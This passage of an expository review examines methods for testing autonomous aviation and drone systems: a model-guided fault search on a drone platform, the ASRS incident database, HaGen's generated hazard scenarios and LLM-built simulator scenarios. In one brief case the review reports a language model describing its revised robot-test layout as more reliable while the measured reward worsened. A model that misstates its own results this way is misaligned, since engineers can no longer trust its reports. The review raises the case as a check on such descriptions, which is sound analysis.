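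The comparison of faults has a different problem, which is that the methods did not search the same version of the platform. Tang and colleagues explain that engineers had already used both baselines thoroughly to find bugs and improve the platform, and that the new method then searched an updated version. The experts' low score therefore partly reflects their earlier success, since repeating their tests would not find bugs that engineers had already fixed. The result is still useful because it shows that the model can find faults after the usual methods have stopped finding them. A fair comparison would give each method the same untouched version of the platform and the same number of flights.

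### Why the model did better

Tang and colleagues multiply the first row of the table by the second and find that all the methods cause a sharp rise in risk on roughly 2% of calls. They attribute the model's success to keeping the risk high, which they say the models do better than the other methods.

That explanation fits only the larger model. Multiplying the first row by the third gives 5.9% and 20.2% of calls for the larger model, 3.0% and 3.2% for the experts, and 2.2% and 1.7% for the smaller model. The smaller model applied less pressure than the experts but found three times as many high-risk scenarios, so something else must have helped it, perhaps the timing of its disturbances or its choice of drones.

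The pressure measure also does not establish cause, because a drone that is already in trouble may stay in trouble whatever the tester does next. Engineers could check whether the last disturbance made a difference by replaying the run without it, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off the shadows in the TaxiNet tests.

The researchers also did not test the parts of their method separately. They report no runs of the model without the action sampler, or of the sampler with random proposals instead of the model's. They varied only the model's size. The larger version found about three times as many high-risk scenarios as the smaller one, which suggests that the learned part matters, but the sampler's contribution is unknown.

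### What happened to the faults

The study sorts failures in general into physical ones, such as structural damage, and task failures, such as navigation errors. It shows pictures of fault cases that the model revealed and the experts had missed, but it does not identify the drones involved or explain what the platform did wrong or why the experts had missed these cases.

It also reports no diagnosis, correction or second test. Meituan's engineers may have done all three, since the company had used earlier test results to improve the platform. But the study doesn't document any resulting improvements, so it provides evidence about a way of finding faults, not about whether the platform became safer. Project Bluebird's trial was much smaller, but its developers published what they changed in Hawk and how it then performed.

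### Discovery rate and operational risk

A method that finds more faults does not necessarily lead to safer software. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared tests that hunt for bugs with tests that imitate normal operation, based on how reliable the software was after engineers fixed what the tests revealed. Neither was always better. Bug hunting can do better if the testers' suspicions are right, but it can also use up time on failures that rarely occur in service.

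A bug that testers find quickly may cause fewer drone crashes in service than one they find slowly. Tang and colleagues estimate that about 5% of real flights have a single disturbance, such as a strong gust, and that in about 0.01% a drone loses its signal just as the wind hits. Suppose, with invented failure rates, that one bug causes a crash in 1 of every 10,000 flights with a gust, and another in 1 of every 100 flights with both problems at once. A tester who can inject either condition at will should find the second bug about 100 times faster. In service, however, the first would cause 5 crashes per million flights and the second only 1.

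Distinct faults are also hard to count. Frankl and colleagues point out that engineers usually identify a fault by the change that corrects it, and different engineers may make different changes. One team might correct a late rerouting decision with a single change and count one fault, while another makes separate changes for wind and for lost connections and counts two. The rate also depends on the length of the test. If a method finds all ten of a platform's bugs in the first million flights, the rate is 10 per million, but it falls to 1 per million if the test continues for another nine million.

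*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The drone study addresses the first. Its published reward has no term for how likely a disturbance is, unlike the reward Lee and colleagues used to test ACAS X. The action sampler removes impossible disturbances but can let through a series of possible ones that would almost never happen together.

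Weighting by likelihood would require a good model of which disturbances occur together. A failed mobile phone mast, for example, could disconnect three drones at once, and a model that treated the three losses as independent would wrongly assign that scenario a negligible probability.

The testers' choice of reward also determines what they find. With the weights in the three-drone example, a near collision that scores 0.9 for collision risk adds 0.54 to the reward, while five steps with a completely failed mission add 1.0 in total. A search for the highest total would therefore favor failed deliveries over near collisions. If no part of the reward rises when a drone enters forbidden airspace, the reward does not guide the search toward that failure.

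## Scenarios generated from incident reports

A search cannot go beyond a fixed list, whether the list is the drone testers' three kinds of disturbance or the parameters of an ODD or a Scenic program. Reports of situations that pilots and controllers have already met can extend the list. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) holds the world's largest collection of voluntary, confidential safety reports from people who work in aviation.

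### What the reports contain

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

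Since April 1976, NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, has run a reporting system that the FAA agreed to fund. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports. Pilots who break a rule by accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report and merge accounts of the same event. They then remove identifying details from reports that merit further analysis and code the facts into fixed categories, such as weather, phase of flight, human factors and result. The finished record contains these codes and the reporter's narrative. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA does not verify the reports it adds to the database.

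### HaGen: from an outcome to a scenario

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, a program that writes new records in this format. The user chooses a result, such as a diverted flight, and can add conditions, such as clear skies on final approach. A language model then fills in the contributing factors from lists of permitted values and writes a matching narrative. HaGen links each scenario to the most similar real reports in a held-out set, so an analyst can compare it with real events.

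Several of the ten results in the experiments, such as a maintenance action or a delayed flight, are not safety-critical events, because the ASRS result field also records what people did about a problem. The prompt also contains an instruction to describe a plane crash, although ASRS forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board instead of processing them.

The researchers tested three small language models on a random sample of 9,964 reports, a fifth of which they held out for testing. Each model wrote 20 scenarios for each result. They tried this with and without three real reports as examples in the prompt, and with and without fine-tuning (further training) on 1,000 reports. A scenario was valid if it had the right format, used only permitted values and had the requested result.

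| Valid scenarios | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no examples | 96% | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| No fine-tuning, three examples | 87% | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning, no examples | 3% | 2% | 14% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning, three examples | 88% | 19% | 19% | 42% |

Mascia and colleagues report that adding examples improved validity by about 52%, a relative increase from 38% to 58% averaged over all settings. Most of the gain came from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning lowered the overall average from 72% to 24%, mainly because the models wrote scenarios with a different result from the one requested, and examples partly reversed this drop. Without fine-tuning, examples raised the average only from 70% to 74%, and they lowered Llama's validity.

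The researchers still chose Llama with examples and no fine-tuning as the best version, because the examples made its factors much more like those in real reports.

### HaGen+ and the plausibility score

In a second version, HaGen+, an evolutionary search chooses the factors instead of the language model. The search varies combinations of factors and keeps those with the highest plausibility score, then the language model writes a narrative for the result. Every set of factors is valid because the search can pick only permitted values.

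The score measures how much of a combination has a precedent in past reports. For a scenario with p causes,

plausibility = δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p),

where C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k causes out of p, and δₖ is how many of those groups have occurred at least once with the chosen result.

Suppose icing and a communication breakdown lead to an emergency landing. In past reports, icing alone and both causes together led to this result, but a communication breakdown alone did not. One of the two single causes has a precedent, as does the only pair, so the score is 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5. The paper also gives a second form of the formula, which divides the total number of groups with a precedent by 2ᵖ − 1. The two forms are not equal, since the second gives 2/3 here, and the paper's worked example uses the first.

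The example also depends on how one counts precedents. A report with both causes shows a communication breakdown occurring with an emergency landing. If it also counts as a precedent for communication breakdown alone, the score rises to 2.

The maximum score is p, so scores for scenarios with different numbers of causes are hard to compare. A five-cause scenario with precedents for each cause, every pair and half of the groups of three scores at least 2.5, which is more than the maximum of 2 for a two-cause scenario.

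A scenario's plausibility also does not measure its probability. Icing and a cracked windscreen would each count as one precedent for an emergency landing, even if icing appeared in 300 reports and a cracked windscreen in only one. Counting the reports would not give a probability either, because the database leaves out uneventful flights. To estimate the risk from icing, engineers would need to know how many aircraft encountered it and landed normally.

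### Realism and novelty

The researchers judged realism by similarity to the test reports. For the factors, they used the Jaccard distance, which is the proportion of the distinct factors in two records that appear in only one of them. It is 0 when the records have the same factors and 1 when they share none. Each scenario's score is its distance from the closest test report. Including three examples in the prompt reduced Llama's average score from 0.80 to 0.54. That was not significantly different from the scores of three evolutionary and three causal methods, and all seven beat random selection.

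The narratives were scored with BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to produce one text as a paraphrase of another. With HaGen+, the standard deviation of these scores fell from 0.12 to 0.02. The narratives were therefore more consistently similar to past reports, but the spread could also be small if they all resembled one another. BARTScore also does not measure whether a narrative agrees with its factors.

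These measures penalise novelty, since an exact copy of a test report would get a perfect score for its factors. The search in HaGen+ requires a Jaccard distance of more than 0.1 from past events, but this is a weak requirement. If the search changed one factor in a 13-factor record, such as "night" to "dusk", the two versions would share 12 of the 14 distinct factors between them, so the distance would be 1 − 12/14 = 0.14 and the altered record would qualify as new.

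Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can be realistic without resembling a past event, and suggest that experts could rate such cases. They use "novel" to mean a combination that nobody has listed before, which need not involve a new kind of failure. Pietrantuono's *Automated Hypotheses Generation via Combinatorial Causal Optimization* (2021) presented an early algorithm in this line of work, which found some novel and realistic hypotheses but left much room to improve the ratio of good ones to bad.

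Splitting the reports by date would better test whether the method can anticipate new kinds of events. Researchers could generate scenarios from reports up to 2020, then check whether any matched later events that were unlike all the earlier ones. They would need a language model trained before the later reports appeared, because the database is public and a newer model may have been trained on them.

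### From a narrative to a simulator run

Before a simulator can run a HaGen scenario as a test, someone has to choose a system under test, give every factor a value, decide what counts as a pass and link the test to a hazard.

The example record in the paper shows why an analyst should read the narrative first. The record's factors describe a cargo aircraft climbing at night in icing conditions, with a failed flight control computer and a communication breakdown. Its narrative describes a warning about the slats (movable panels at the front of the wings) during an approach, after which the crew briefs the flight attendants and makes a passenger announcement. The factors and narrative appear to describe two different flights, but the record would pass a check of its format and permitted values.

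Suppose an analyst uses all the factors except the failed computer to test an air traffic control agent such as Hawk. The values below are invented.

| Factor in the record | Setting in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Climb | Aircraft B starts at 14,000 feet and needs to reach 20,000 |
| Icing | B climbs at 800 feet per minute instead of the expected 2,000 |
| Communication breakdown | B's crew hears the agent's second instruction up to 3 minutes late |
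| Night and poor visibility | The pilots cannot see other aircraft |
| None | Aircraft A is level at 17,000 feet and comes within 5 nautical miles of B after 3 minutes |

The analyst has to add aircraft A because HaGen leaves out the ASRS fields that describe a second aircraft. The pass criterion is that the two aircraft always stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

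The agent clears B to 20,000 feet, expecting it to be well above A in time. After one minute B has reached only 14,800 feet, so the agent tells it to stop at 16,000, which it will reach in another 90 seconds. If the crew hears the instruction after 60 seconds, B levels off 1,000 feet below A and the agent passes. If the crew hears it after 120 seconds, B is already at 16,400 feet and the aircraft have lost separation. The same narrative covers both safe and unsafe concrete scenarios, so the tester has to run a range of delays and climb rates to find where the outcome becomes unsafe.

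Reports are a poor source of exact values for these settings. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. A report can indicate that ice slowed the climb, but the range of climb rates should come from performance data.

The test is fair because the agent could have ensured separation by first clearing B only to 16,000 feet. Hawk repeatedly failed to ensure separation in its examination.

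Finally, the analyst would record the hazard, its severity and the requirement that the test checks. The hazard here is a loss of separation when an aircraft climbs slowly and its crew misses an instruction. Mascia and colleagues leave this work to qualified analysts and present HaGen only as a source of candidate scenarios.

### Language models that write runnable scenarios

Language models can do some of the conversion. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) uses them to write air traffic scenarios that run directly in Project Bluebird's digital twin. The user describes the traffic in words, and the model gives each aircraft an entry time, route, speed and heights in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

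To simplify the geometry, the researchers represented the routes as a network of points 20 nautical miles apart. Two aircraft interact if they reach the same point at the same moment or swap neighbouring points in one step. A program can therefore, without an instructor, count the interactions and check whether the scenario matches the request.

One benchmark required scenarios with 30 aircraft at a single height and no interactions. GPT-5 managed this in all ten test sectors, while random scenarios averaged 28.4 interacting pairs. Producing an exact number of interactions was harder. Most of the 2025 models did little or no better than random, although GPT-5 was nearly perfect.

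This method could place aircraft A in the icing example, but Gould and colleagues leave unexpected events to future work, so engineers would still have to add the ice and the missed instruction. Instructors also have not yet formally assessed how well the scenarios meet subtler requests.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) added feedback from the simulator. Its experiment tested a simulated ground robot, not an aviation system. The robot, whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles.

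1. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements, and writes layouts of tiles and obstacles in JSON.
2. A second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it.
3. The simulator runs each layout 50 times, because the controller's choices are partly random.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise it looks at recent scenarios and tries something different.

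The robot completed fewer runs and collided more often in 512 layouts from this loop than in 512 from each of two random generators, but the loop's layouts covered a narrower range. The language model usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions. Crowding may therefore explain some of the difference in failures. Comparing the layouts with those from a random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would show how much the arrangement contributed.

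Some layouts also had more than 10 obstacles, which the prompt did not allow. A failure in such a layout may lie outside the robot's ODD, so it is weak evidence of whether the robot meets its requirements. Hodge and colleagues recommend catching such errors with ordinary software instead of lengthening the prompt.

The model's descriptions of its layouts also need checking. The model described one revised layout as having fewer obstacles near the start, to improve reliability and reduce crashes. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 over 50 runs, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15 and the average reward fell from −42.9 to −105.8.

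The researchers group failures by the themes in these descriptions, such as dense clusters of obstacles near the start, and list each theme as a triggering condition in a hazard table. This lets engineers trace a failure back to a layout, which HaGen does not allow because it never runs a system. But the cause is still a hypothesis, because the researchers kept no detailed logs of the robot's actions and did not report removing a cluster to see whether the failure disappeared. They leave retraining and a second test to future work.

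### What the reports leave out

ASRS depends on someone surviving an event, noticing it and deciding to report it. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles could have filed a report, but the crew of Flight 514 died when they hit it. The FAA notes that people also differ in how much they know about the system and how motivated they are to use it. The offer of immunity may also attract reports from people who have broken a rule.

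The mix of reporters can change for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, controllers' share of annual reports rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, apparently because of a new reporting programme for controllers. In February 2026, controllers filed 3% of reports (266 of 8,846), and airline and air taxi pilots filed just over half.

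For these reasons, the FAA advises against using ASRS to determine distributions or trends but considers it very effective for identifying hazards. HaGen+'s plausibility score suits hazard identification in one respect, because a hundred reports of the same combination count no more than one. However, the score does not account for missing reports, so a combination that nobody reported adds nothing to it, however often that combination occurs.

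Few aircraft carry AI systems, so reports about them are bound to be scarce. ASRS can still supply situations that an AI system may face, such as ice, a misheard clearance or a confusing taxiway. Most of its reports describe how people and conventional equipment behaved, so they cannot yet show much about how a neural network would fail in those situations. A generator that copies the patterns in these reports will tend to produce human mistakes, such as those caused by distraction or fatigue, that an AI agent would not make.

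Relevant reports may come sooner from drone operators. NASA has had a separate report form for them since about 2021, and its *ASRS Coding Taxonomy* (2024) includes entries for drone operations such as hovering and returning home.

Even a reported AI failure may be hard to find in the database. An earlier version of NASA's taxonomy has four codes for a component's problem: design, failed, improperly operated and malfunctioning. If a neural network guiding a landing mistakes a taxiway for the runway, its computer and camera may both be working normally, and the pilot may know only that the aircraft turned left. One analyst might code this as a design problem and another as a malfunction, and neither code would show that a neural network was involved.
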